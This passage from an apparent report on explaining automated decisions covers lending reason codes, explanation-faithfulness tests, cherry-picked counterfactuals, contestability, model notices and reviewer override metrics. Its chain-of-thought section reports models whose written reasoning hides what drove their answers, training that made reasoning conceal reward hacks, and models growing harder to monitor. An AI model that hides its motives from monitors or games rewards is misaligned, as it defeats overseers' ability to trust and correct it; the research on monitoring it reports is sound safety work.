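American lenders usually give their reasons as reason codes, which are standard phrases, such as "debt ratio too high", for the factors on which the applicant lost the most points. The official commentary on Regulation B leaves the method of selection to the lender. It accepts comparing the applicant with the average of all applicants or with the average of those who scored at or just above the passing mark. Compared with all applicants, the woman in the loan example lost most on missed payments. Suppose that people who only just pass have, on average, an income of 35, a debt ratio of 40 and 1.75 missed payments. Compared with them, she lost 20 points on income, 15 on her debt ratio and 10 on missed payments, so her letter would list income first and missed payments last. Either letter would be accurate, but she could not tell which comparison the bank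 had made.

### Models that people can read directly

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should use models simple enough to read for high-stakes decisions, instead of trying to explain complicated ones. She reasoned that any explanation of a complicated model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that was always right would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. She also argued that simple models often predict just as well when the inputs are meaningful facts such as income or age. She gave the example of a short set of rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

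Rudin's argument for readable models is weaker when the data are X-rays or free text. A pixel or word means little by itself, and a short formula based on pixels usually predicts badly. Even for simple data, Rudin acknowledges that an accurate, readable model can take more expert work to build. A points table with 200 rows may also be too long to follow in practice.

A readable model also does not determine which reasons to give. The loan formula has only three inputs, yet any of them can be the main reason for the refusal, depending on the comparison. But an outsider can check each of these explanations with a pocket calculator. Hinns and colleagues note that retail banks have long favoured simple scorecards, by custom rather than legal obligation. Since a lender can usually build a simple scorecard, it seems fair to expect one that chooses a more complicated model to show how much accuracy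 it gains.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

According to Sovrano and colleagues, a faithful explanation should include only inputs that influenced the output, omit none that did, and cover the model's full rationale. They separately consider stability, which requires that similar cases receive similar explanations.

Researchers often test an attribution by changing inputs and measuring how far the output moves. It should move a lot for the inputs ranked highest and little for those ranked lowest. The result can depend on how the auditor changes the inputs. Suppose missed payments rank highest in the explanation of an applicant's score. If the auditor sets each input in turn to its average, the score moves by 60 points for missed payments, 45 for the debt ratio and 40 for income, which supports the explanation. But the explanation fails if the auditor instead changes each input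 by 10 percent, because the score then moves by only 8 points for missed payments, compared with 13.5 for the debt ratio and 12 for income.

The result therefore depends on how the tester changes the inputs. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that a tester can choose changes that guarantee a perfect score for SHAP or LIME. In the loan example, setting values to the average just recalculates the Shapley values. Altered inputs can also describe people who do not exist. A 10 percent change gives the applicant 1.8 missed payments, and the model's response to such a case may reveal little about how it treats real applicants.

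Rawal and colleagues show how far explanation methods can disagree by applying four of them to a neural network's prediction of diabetes for one patient. A method based on gradients, which measure the effect of very small changes in the inputs, ranked family history first. SHAP ranked blood glucose first. It also showed the patient's body mass index counting against the prediction, whereas LIME and a fourth method, integrated gradients, showed it counting in favour.

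These results may differ without any method being wrong, because a gradient measures the effect of a small change and a Shapley value measures the difference from an average. But anyone who wants to give the patient a useful account of her body mass index must first choose between them. Developers have also not always tested their methods carefully. Rawal and colleagues cite a review of about 300 papers that proposed new explanation methods, and a third of those papers evaluated their methods only with anecdotes.

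### Telling apart models that predict equally well

Two models can make nearly the same predictions for different reasons. For example, a lender's model could use postcodes instead of missed payments and still approve almost the same people. Researchers call a group of models that perform about equally well a Rashomon set. An auditor who cannot tell the models apart by their predictions might try to do so with explanations.

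Rawal and colleagues found that some common ways of grading explanations miss how heavily a model relies on each input. These methods compare an explanation with a supposed correct answer, such as the weights in a simple formula, but check only how the inputs rank in importance and whether each counted for or against the result. Such a check can't distinguish a model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 from one with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, although the first relies much more heavily on one input.

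The AXE test uses only real cases. To test the claim that missed payments mattered most in refusing an applicant, it finds the past applicants with the most similar number of missed payments and checks whether the model's outputs for them predict its output for this applicant. It repeats this for every decision, using whichever inputs each explanation ranks highest. If the explanations are good, the predictions will usually be right.

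Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on a harder problem, detecting explanations that a provider has manipulated to make a model look fairer than it is. They used models that decided by race or gender, while standard explanation methods attributed their decisions to an unrelated factor. In all ten set-ups, which used data on lending and criminal justice, AXE scored the true explanation above the false one. Of the two usual tests, which alter inputs, one failed in three set-ups and the other in seven.

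Each model in this experiment relied on a single protected characteristic, so the true explanation was unusually easy to recognise. AXE also measures whether an input predicts the output, not whether the model uses it. In the Dutch student grant checks, a student's origin helped predict selection even though the rule did not include it. AXE could therefore give a fairly good score to an explanation based on origin. That score would be a useful warning of indirect discrimination, but the explanation would misdescribe the rule.

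Popoola and Sheppard argue that no method that explains a model from its outputs can certify that the model reasons fairly. In their example, two applicants differ only in their protected group, and both get their loans. The model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income, so it treats them differently even though the outcome is the same. An auditor has to assume something about how the characteristics affect one another to establish that group membership caused the difference, and outputs alone cannot confirm that assumption. AXE's results are compatible with this argument, because a test can expose some misleading explanations without proving that a model is fair.

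### What a choice of counterfactuals can hide

A provider can also mislead people with an explanation that is true. Hinns and colleagues imagine a lender, Bob, who refuses Alice a loan and tells her that she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is correct, but the model would also have approved her if she had been a man. Bob says he prefers explanations that change as few inputs as possible, so he should have given her that explanation instead. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it is not the best available by the provider's own criterion.

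The provider can get around this definition by choosing the criterion after seeing the explanations. In another of their examples, the applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The model would approve her if she were a man with an income of €28,000, which changes two inputs. It would also approve her if she were 31 and had a permanent job and an income of €26,000, which changes three. The first explanation reveals the role of gender and is better if the criterion is the fewest changes. The second is slightly closer to the applicant by a standard measure of distance, at 1.025 against 1.044. A lender that has seen both can therefore avoid revealing the role of gender by claiming that it always uses distance.

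An auditor's ability to detect a manipulated explanation depends on her access. Hinns and colleagues first gave an imaginary auditor everything the provider disclosed: the model, the search program, its random settings and the ranking rule. The provider claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that changed sex, marital status or relationship. The auditor found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, but eight of the first 100 explanations broke the stated rule. At that rate, a random sample of ten would miss the problem about 43 percent of the time.

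With less access, the auditor has to look for signs that the explanations are worse than they should be, and these signs are unreliable. Hinns and colleagues ran DiCE on 500 cases with different random settings, sometimes letting it change every input and sometimes preventing it from changing the sensitive ones. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the restricted search produced explanations with fewer changes on average, so the explanations that hid the sensitive inputs looked better.

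An outsider who sees only the explanations can usually prove nothing unless they contradict what the provider says about its model. If the bank says it uses a points formula, the applicant's counterfactuals imply that 11.25 thousand of income is worth the same as 15 points of debt ratio. Another refused applicant's letter should imply the same rate. If it does not, and rounding cannot explain the difference, the bank's description is false.

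Even with full access, an auditor cannot see which other explanations the provider generated and discarded. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the ranking rule, the random settings and the amount of computing in advance, ideally through an industry-wide standard. The bank could give an outside party a hash of these choices before it explains its first refusal, and log every counterfactual the software finds.

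This matters even when no sensitive characteristic is involved. If the bank tells the applicant only that she needed an income of 41.25, she has no reason to question the record of her missed payments, whose source the bank failed to log.

### Whether a language model's stated reasoning explains its answer

A language model that assesses loan applications can write out its reasoning before it makes a recommendation. This text, known as a chain of thought, may leave out what drove the recommendation, even though it reads like an explanation. Researchers mostly study this problem as "monitorability", which is how well a reader can predict a particular property of the model's behaviour from the reasoning.

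In a typical experiment, testers introduce an influence and check whether the model's reasoning reveals it. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes tests with influences such as hints about the answer to a science question, stored user information that could sway the model's advice, and suggestions that encourage a wrong moral judgement. A second model, the monitor, reads the reasoning without seeing the final answer. For loans, a tester could add a line to half of the applications saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the model recommends refusal more often for those applications but its reasoning mentions only debts and income, the reasoning is not faithful.

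*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper from December 2025, scores such tests by multiplying the share of affected answers that the monitor catches by the share of other answers that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 90 percent scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. The paper found most leading models fairly but not perfectly monitorable. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, says that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. It also reports a widespread worry that changes in training could destroy this advantage.

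A model's written reasoning can describe its steps accurately and still omit what caused its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes monitoring the process (the steps a model took) from monitoring influence (why it gave its answer). For example, a model might calculate an applicant's debt ratio correctly in its reasoning but recommend refusal because of her name.

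A model's written reasoning would be weak evidence if the model could change it on request. In March 2026, OpenAI tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks with instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. According to *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, the models complied in between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of cases. They often failed even after their reasoning mentioned that they were breaking the instruction. OpenAI found these results reassuring, but the ability to follow a rule about lowercase letters is only a rough proxy for the ability to hide a motive.

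The outlook had worsened by November, when *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) examined how OpenAI's methods of building models affect monitorability. It assessed this indirectly, by measuring how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could do more without written reasoning, and some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, could increase a model's control over its reasoning, as could training on text written by other models. In March, however, OpenAI had found that a small open model's control fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning.

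Neither measure proves that reasoning is unfaithful, since a model that could answer without written reasoning may still write down how it reaches its answer. Wang and colleagues call the measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. Other evidence supports this expectation. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model's reasoning contained less evidence of its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from its tests of unreleased models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

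Training can make reasoning look better while making it less informative. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety documentation for Gemini 4 Argon on a small experimental run in which training put direct pressure on the reasoning text. Reward hacks are tricks that earn a model credit without doing the task properly. The reasoning failed to mention 11.2 percent of them at the start of the run and 36.4 percent at the end. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, that share stayed about the same. A provider that trains a model to write reasoning that auditors like may therefore make the text more presentable without improving the model's decisions.

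It may be possible to train models to make their reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that carried more information about their output, without using a monitor in training. Monitorability improved in all three models whose reasoning they or others had previously made less revealing. It is not yet clear how well this works on a leading commercial model.

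Many deployers never see a model's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that, as of May 2026, OpenAI returned summaries of the reasoning, while several Anthropic models left it out by default. A summary can be unfaithful to the reasoning, which can itself be unfaithful to what drove the answer.

A bank can test a stated reason without seeing inside the model. If the stated reason for recommending refusal is two missed payments, the bank can change the number to zero and run each version of the application 100 times, because a single pair of runs might differ by chance. If the model recommends refusal just as often without the missed payments, they did not cause the recommendation.

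### Comparing the methods with the AI Act's requirements

Sovrano and colleagues published a comparison in April 2026 that matches ten explanation methods to provisions of the AI Act. They leave out models that people can read directly and consider only methods that work on any model. For each provision, they identify the properties that the law requires an explanation to have. In their reading, an explanation to an affected person under Article 86 must be faithful, stable and short, but need not cover the model's full rationale. Technical documentation under Article 11 needs more detail and must describe the model as a whole.

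Each method was then rated from 1 to 5 on each property. SHAP received 5 for both of the faithfulness properties that Article 86 requires, 4 for both aspects of robustness and 3 for brevity. Dividing these ratings by 5 gives 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for brevity, which average 0.80. Properties that the law requires only in part count for less.

| Provision | What the explanation must cover | Highest scores |
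|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | One decision, after the event | SHAP 0.80, Anchors 0.68, RuleSHAP 0.67 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | Single outputs and the whole model, for deployers | SHAP 0.84, RuleSHAP 0.70, PDP 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | The whole model, before use | SHAP 0.76, RuleSHAP 0.73, PDP 0.70 |

Anchors finds a short rule that almost always leads to the same output, such as "refuse if there are two missed payments and the debt ratio is above 40". RuleSHAP uses Shapley values to build a set of such rules. A partial dependence plot (PDP) is a curve showing how the average output changes with one input. DiCE, the counterfactual tool, ties with RuleSHAP under Article 86 if one applies the same calculation to its ratings. LIME scores 0.40, the lowest of the nine methods that fit the article.

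The decimals suggest more precision than the method supports. Sovrano and colleagues began with estimates from ChatGPT and revised every one after reading the research, so the ratings are informed opinions rather than measurements. The leading methods stayed the same when they varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the ratings, which are just as open to dispute. SHAP's top rating for including only inputs that contribute is hard to reconcile with Rawal and colleagues' models, which used race or gender while SHAP identified other inputs.

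Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that a high score does not prove compliance. Article 86 covers the main elements of the decision, and none of the ten methods can explain why the loan officer confirmed the refusal. A list of Shapley values would also not show the applicant what change would have led to a different result, which is information the Court of Justice suggested giving in the Dun & Bradstreet case. Sovrano and colleagues propose using an attribution as the main evidence and adding counterfactuals to make it easier to understand. The bank could tell the applicant that missed payments and her debt ratio counted most against her, compared with the average applicant, and that the system would have recommended approval if her debt ratio had been 30. It could add that the officer found no grounds to depart from the recommendation.

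## Using an explanation to correct or change a decision

An applicant refused by a bank can contest the decision or seek recourse. Contestation means trying to have the decision overturned as wrong, so she needs to know what the bank relied on in order to check it. Recourse means changing her circumstances to get a better decision in future, so she needs to know what she can change and by how much.

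American lenders have to use one notice to help people correct a decision or change it. According to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024), these notices should reveal discrimination and data errors, and show people how to get approval later. Lenders usually list the inputs that mattered most to the prediction, which can leave people with "reasons without recourse". For example, if a notice correctly lists two missed payments, the borrower cannot change that history.

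### Two missed payments that belong to someone else

Suppose the two missed payments in the loan example belong to another woman with the same name, and the applicant has never missed one. With the correct data, she scores 485 instead of 405, so the system recommends approval and the officer approves the loan.

The bank's original attribution was faithful, because missed payments lowered the applicant's score the most. But an attribution takes the inputs as given, so it would have been the same if the missed payments had been hers. With the correct data, her payment history would have counted 20 points in her favour, because applicants have missed half a payment on average.

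Whether she discovers the error depends on how much the bank tells her. If its letter mentions only "payment history", she may assume that she once paid a bill late. If the letter gives the input value and its source, such as two missed payments on a credit card opened in 2019, and she has never had that card, she will know at once that something is wrong. The bank's record lacks the source, so the bank would have to trace it before writing such a letter.

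Advice on recourse could even hide the mistake. If the bank told her only that she needed a debt ratio of 30 percent, she might spend two years paying off debt, reapply and get a loan she had qualified for all along, and the false payments would still be on her file.

### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define contestability as the counterpart of recourse. Contesting a decision means presuming that it may be incorrect and looking for evidence to challenge and possibly overturn it. They judge correctness by the decision-maker's own standards, which is practical because most disputes never reach a court. A bank, for example, wants to lend to people who will repay, but it cannot know who will, so it approves applicants whose estimated chance of repayment is high enough. A refusal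 can therefore be wrong because the applicant would have repaid, or because her true data, correctly assessed, put her above the bank's threshold.

By this test, common explanation methods provide little. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 German credit cases and found an applicant whom it refused but would have approved if the amount requested had been 1,382 instead of 1,344. Asking for more money should not make approval more likely, so the model must be wrong somewhere, but its mistake could be the approval at 1,382 rather than the refusal at 1,344. The researchers also prove similar results for counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors. If an explanation conflicts with a person's correct intuition about how the model should behave, it shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near her case. Most models make such errors, so a bank could admit this one and stand by its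 refusal.

The model in this example was poor. It was right in 68 percent of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70 percent. A real lender's model may produce such obvious anomalies less often, but the logical point holds however often they occur.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. One is evidence that an input value was incorrect. If an applicant refused by a bank proves that she missed no payments, and the model would have approved her with the correct data, the bank can defend its refusal only by doubting its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see the data used about them and test the model with other values.

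Another kind is overruling evidence, meaning relevant facts the model never considered. A student flagged by software for cheating can produce her drafts, and a loan applicant might produce a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who uses extra evidence optimally will not make more mistakes on average. In practice, applicants will submit only evidence that helps them, and the bank has no tested model for weighing it, so the outcome depends on negotiation.

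The remaining kind is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the bank trains 100 models in the same way, and 30 of them would approve the applicant. Whichever decision is right, at least 30 models are wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that a model drawn at random has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong in her case. Such disagreement seems weaker than proof of false data. If refusing her is correct, all 70 models that refuse her are right, including the bank's. The disagreement is a good reason to look at her case again, but not enough to approve the loan.

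They say the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all this evidence, partly because Article 22 lets them express their view and contest the decision. An applicant with false data in her file does not need to show that Article 22 covers her case, because the GDPR separately gives people the right to see their personal data and have errors corrected.

### What counterfactuals can contribute

Huang and Grote (2026) use a lower standard in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, under which information supports contestation if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it would not by itself overturn the decision. By this standard, counterfactuals can be useful, especially for challenging discrimination. A rejected job applicant may have sufficient grounds for a challenge if he learns that the model would have offered him an interview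 had he been white. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

In other cases, a person needs more than the counterfactual. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, whose poor results on personality tests led employers to reject him for low-skilled jobs. A counterfactual could confirm that better results would have got him an interview. He would still have to show that his results reflected his bipolar disorder and that the disorder did not affect his work.

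A counterfactual that helps with contestation is usually useless for recourse, because people cannot change their race or age to get a loan. It can also be hard to find. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her gender were changed, but accept her if both were. With five such yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 combinations to check. If the model has no input for the characteristic, as in the Dutch student grant checks, nobody can test it this way.

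Counterfactuals are also an unreliable way to find false data, since the one the bank provides may not mention the wrong input. Huang and Grote recommend the simpler check of asking the person whether the data on file are correct. A bank could do this before making its decision.

For other kinds of error, Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the system. The limit protects other people's data and the model. If the bank answered with scores, four well-chosen questions would reveal the entire loan formula. Case workers also cost money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is reasonable.

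### Legal reasons instead of technical ones

Łukasz Górski argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that technical explanations are the wrong thing to give consumers. He distinguishes how someone reaches a decision from how she justifies it. A judge has to state the facts, the law and the argument that connects them, but nobody expects her to describe which of her neurons fired. In Górski's view, a bank should likewise give the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and its reasoning. It should not simply point to the score, just as a court should not justify a judgment merely by saying that an expert decided the matter.

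*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) also suggests requiring AI systems to give legally valid justifications, as people expect of human decision-makers. This would help the applicant with false data on her file, because a proper statement of the facts would include the two missed payments, and she could dispute them.

The main danger is that a justification can be legally sound without being the real reason for a decision. A bank could refuse a customer because of her postcode and then write a convincing letter about her debts. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that an unfaithful explanation can suggest principled reasoning while concealing bias. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that American lenders must state the factors they actually scored, which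 helps to prevent them from hiding discrimination behind an innocuous reason. A legal justification therefore needs a faithful technical explanation behind it, even if the customer never sees it.

Górski is also too dismissive of numbers. He considers formulas and weights useless to consumers, partly because lawyers in earlier studies struggled with the output of explanation software. But those lawyers were reading passages that software had highlighted, not three figures about their own finances. The applicant needs to know that the bank counted two missed payments. She also needs to know that without them she would have scored 485, above the threshold of 450, because this shows the error changed the recommendation.

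Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications, but acknowledges that the models may present false information as fact. He is working on logical rules to support them.

### True reasons that do not help

A true reason for a refusal can still be bad advice if other reasons for the refusal remain. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has more than $100,000 in net assets and owns a home it could live in. Under the rules, either fact alone bars it from admission. A language model, Gemma-4-12B, explained the refusal by citing only the assets. If the family brought its assets below the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

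To measure how often this happens, Arunkumar V turned seven sets of rules into programs that decide each case exactly. Four govern access to computer systems, and three govern American food assistance, public housing and student aid. Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations of refusals in up to 420 invented cases. Another model listed the facts each explanation cited. A program then checked whether any change to those facts would reverse the decision without changing what the person asked for. The table shows how often such a change existed.

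| Reasons for the refusal | 11 small open models | Five leading commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 59% | 99% |
| Three | 33% | 98% |
| Four or more | 12% | 84% |

Checking whether an explanation was true did not reveal whether acting on it would succeed. In refusals with several reasons, explanations that cited a true reason were no more likely to help than others. Arunkumar V asked three language models to judge whether the cited reasons were true. They rated 84 to 89 percent of explanations highly, but these ratings were a poor guide to which ones would work. When asked whether acting on an explanation would succeed, one of the judges, GPT-6 Luna, identified the useful explanations very well. An auditor who tests only whether a bank's stated reasons are true could therefore miss that acting on them would fail.

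Asking the models to name every rule behind the refusal raised the success rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had started below 90 percent. Asking three small models to state exactly what the person should change made almost no difference. These three models did best, averaging 95 percent, when the prompt included a complete list of reasons calculated from the rules. An organisation that controls its decision rules can provide such a list.

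These success rates are based on a lenient test, in which an explanation counts as helpful if any change to the facts it cites would change the decision, even a change it did not suggest. When Arunkumar V asked the same three small models what to change and followed their advice exactly, the advice led to approval only 17 to 21 percent of the time. However, the invented cases do not reflect how often real applicants have several reasons against them, so the study cannot show how many people receive such advice.

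The loan formula, unlike these rules, allows a higher income to make up for a high debt ratio. But suppose the bank also refused anyone who had been in their job for less than a year, and the applicant had started hers eight months ago. If the bank's letter mentioned only the missed payments, she could prove that they were not hers, raise her score to 485 and still be refused the loan.

### What a usable notice contains

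A person needs more than a clear explanation to challenge a decision. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, lists five points at which a challenge can fail. The person may receive no reason, lack evidence to test the reason given, have nowhere to appeal, face a reviewer with no clear standard, or win without getting the error corrected.

Stewart also examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. People with at least some access to evidence won 101 of the 109 cases that had ended, while those with none won one of 11. As Stewart acknowledges, this does not prove that access to evidence helps people win, because people with strong cases may be more likely to obtain evidence or go to court. The group without access is also very small.

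For the loan refusal, a notice covering these points might look like this. The card account details and review arrangements are invented.

| Part of the notice | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | A loan officer refused application 2071 on 3 March 2026. She considered a computer-generated score of 405, and the system recommends approval from 450. She found no grounds to depart from its recommendation. |
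| Data used | Income of 30 thousand (payslips, 2 March); debt ratio of 45 percent (loan statements, 28 February); two missed payments (credit agency report, 27 February, card account opened in 2019) |
| Reasons | Compared with the average applicant, you lost 60 points for missed payments, 45 for your debt ratio and 40 for your income. No other rule stood in the way of approval. |
| If the data are wrong | Tell us which item is wrong. We will check it with the source and calculate your score again. Without the missed payments, it would be 485. |
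| If the data are right | With a debt ratio of 30 percent and no other changes, you would have scored 450. We may change our criteria before you apply again. |
| Other evidence | You may send us information that the score does not include. |
| Review | Write to the address below by 3 April. A different officer, who can reverse the decision, will reply within 14 days. If correct data bring your score to 450 or more, we will approve the loan unless we give you a new, specific reason. |

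The row on reasons has to cover the whole decision, including any hard rules and the officer's own grounds. The official commentary on Regulation B says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, which makes sense when the reasons are minor factors in a score. But if five rules each bar approval, leaving one out could make the advice useless to the applicant. Arunkumar V recommends naming every reason or at least saying that more than one applies.

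Sometimes no advice will help. In the three sets of benefit rules, between 45 and 86 percent of the possible refusals with several reasons were based on facts that the applicant could not reasonably change, such as citizenship. In those cases, the notice should state this so that the person can concentrate on checking the data or look for help elsewhere.

A bank may worry that such a notice reveals too much about its formula. The bank could leave out the points for each input and still list the data, their sources and a way to have them corrected, so that the applicant can find the error. She needs to know the source even after the bank has approved her loan, because if the credit agency keeps the other woman's missed payments on her file, the next lender may refuse her for the same reason.

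## Whether human reviewers use AI advice well

The notice to the refused applicant promises that a different officer will look at her case again. Organisations often point to human review when someone questions a decision aid. DWP kept its advances model in use despite the findings of its fairness assessment, partly because an employee makes every decision. This defence depends on the employee noticing when the system is wrong. An organisation can test whether its staff do so by logging each recommendation beside the final decision.

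### Counting overrides and their results

An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the system's recommendation. Three measures describe how well reviewers use this power:

Override rate = overrides ÷ all reviewed cases

Share of AI errors caught = wrong recommendations that reviewers overrode ÷ all wrong recommendations

Share of correct advice overturned = right recommendations that reviewers overrode ÷ all right recommendations

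Suppose a system makes yes-or-no recommendations in 1,000 cases and is right in 900 of them. Reviewers override 60 recommendations, correcting 20 errors and overturning 40 correct recommendations. They have therefore corrected 20 percent of the system's 100 errors and overturned 4.4 percent of its 900 correct recommendations. The final decisions are right in 900 + 20 − 40 = 880 cases, so the review has reduced accuracy from 90 to 88 percent.

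The override rate of 6 percent does not by itself show that the staff reviewed the advice carefully. The table compares them with two other teams. The second team also overrides 60 recommendations but corrects an error in 50 of them, and the third approves every recommendation without reading it.

| | Team in the example | Second team | Third team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 6% | 6% | 0% |
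| AI errors caught | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| Correct advice overturned | 4.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Final accuracy | 88% | 94% | 90% |

The third team does no work and still gets better results than the first. For yes-or-no decisions, review improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. This becomes harder as the system improves, because reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more chances to overturn correct advice. If the system is right 90 percent of the time, reviewers must catch errors at more than nine times the rate at which they overturn correct advice. If it is right 99 percent of the time, the ratio must be more than 99 to 1.

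Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, although they seldom do equal harm. If the 20 corrected errors were wrongful refusals of a benefit and the 40 new errors were small overpayments, the review would still be worthwhile as long as a wrongful refusal did more than twice as much harm as an overpayment. An auditor should therefore calculate the measures separately for approvals and refusals.

She should also be careful about judging individuals. With 20 of 60 overrides right, the team's true success rate is probably between 23 and 46 percent, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the team's result. But for one officer who was right in two of six, the same calculation gives a range from about 10 to 70 percent.

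### What reviewers would have decided alone

The log of a finished review does not show what the reviewer thought before seeing the AI's recommendation. A reviewer who agrees with correct advice may have assessed the case independently or just followed the system. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on this problem, 20 of which had people decide alone first, then see the AI's advice and have the chance to change their minds.

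This procedure allows two further measures. Among cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which she kept her answer. Among cases in which she was wrong at first and the AI was right, relative AI reliance is the share in which she switched.

Suppose the reviewers in the worked example had recorded their own answers before seeing the system's advice. In the 100 cases where the system was wrong, they were initially right in 60 but kept that answer in only 20 of them, so their relative self-reliance was 33 percent. In the 900 cases where the system was right, they were initially wrong in 240 and switched in 200 of them, so their relative AI reliance was 83 percent. Without the advice, they would have been right in 720 of the 1,000 cases. The advice therefore raised their accuracy from 72 to 88 percent, and a provider could truthfully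 advertise that improvement even though the system alone would have reached 90 percent.

Asking officers to decide every case twice would take time, but a bank could do it for a random sample. DWP's employees never see a risk rating, so they cannot defer to one. The department can use its control group to compare how often they reject flagged requests with how often they reject other requests.

### Right answers that never come to light

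All these measures require someone to know the right answer. Sometimes it becomes known later, as when a biopsy confirms or rules out a tumour that software had flagged. In other cases, the answer can be found in a document, or a panel of experts decides the case again without seeing the AI's advice or the first reviewer's decision. But experts can make the same mistakes as the original reviewer, and they may reasonably disagree about some decisions, such as whom to shortlist for a job.

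In lending, a bank can see whether applicants repay only if it approves them. Suppose a system recommends approving 600 applicants and refusing 400, and loan officers override 30 recommendations of each kind. The bank still lends to 600 people, including the 30 whom officers approved against the system's advice, so it can later check those overrides against repayment records. It cannot check the 30 overrides that turned a recommended approval into a refusal, or find out how many of the 370 confirmed refusals were mistakes.

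A bank that judges its loan officers only by the loans that default will see their mistaken approvals but not their mistaken refusals. Officers who know this have a reason to confirm every AI recommendation to refuse a loan.

The bank could fill part of the gap by lending to a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse. Some would default, which costs the bank money and may harm the borrowers, so it would be sensible to limit the sample to small loans and scores just below the threshold. The bank would then learn little about applicants with much lower scores. It could also look up whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, but people another lender accepted may be better risks than those everyone refused.

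Successful appeals are another source of evidence, but people who appeal are not a random sample. They may have stronger cases, more time or better advice than those who don't appeal. They may also submit new information, so a reversal does not prove that the first reviewer misjudged the information she had.

### Experiments with explanations

Early evidence did not show that explanations help reviewers tell good advice from bad. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that people who received an explanation made no better decisions than people who saw only the AI's prediction. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

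Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's prediction from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 people visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. The participants first answered alone and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Finally, they could change their answer again after seeing an explanation, which was either a text by a language model or a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced the prediction.

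| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but only the explanation made them more confident, and it did not improve their accuracy. Even with help, they remained far less accurate than the AI, although the researchers had told them its accuracy, about 76 percent.

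*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with a similar result. Its 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by the language model GPT-4o. Three groups also received an explanation, which was neutral for one group, somewhat persuasive for another and extremely persuasive for the third. The researchers had expected persuasive explanations to reduce participants' accuracy, but none of the explanations changed it noticeably.

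People who read a neutral explanation followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only the prediction, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. This may be why their accuracy did not improve. Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, but they slowed people down. GPT-4o is now an old model. Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of newer models and do not expect the results to differ much, though they did not repeat the experiment.

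### When explanations reduced overreliance

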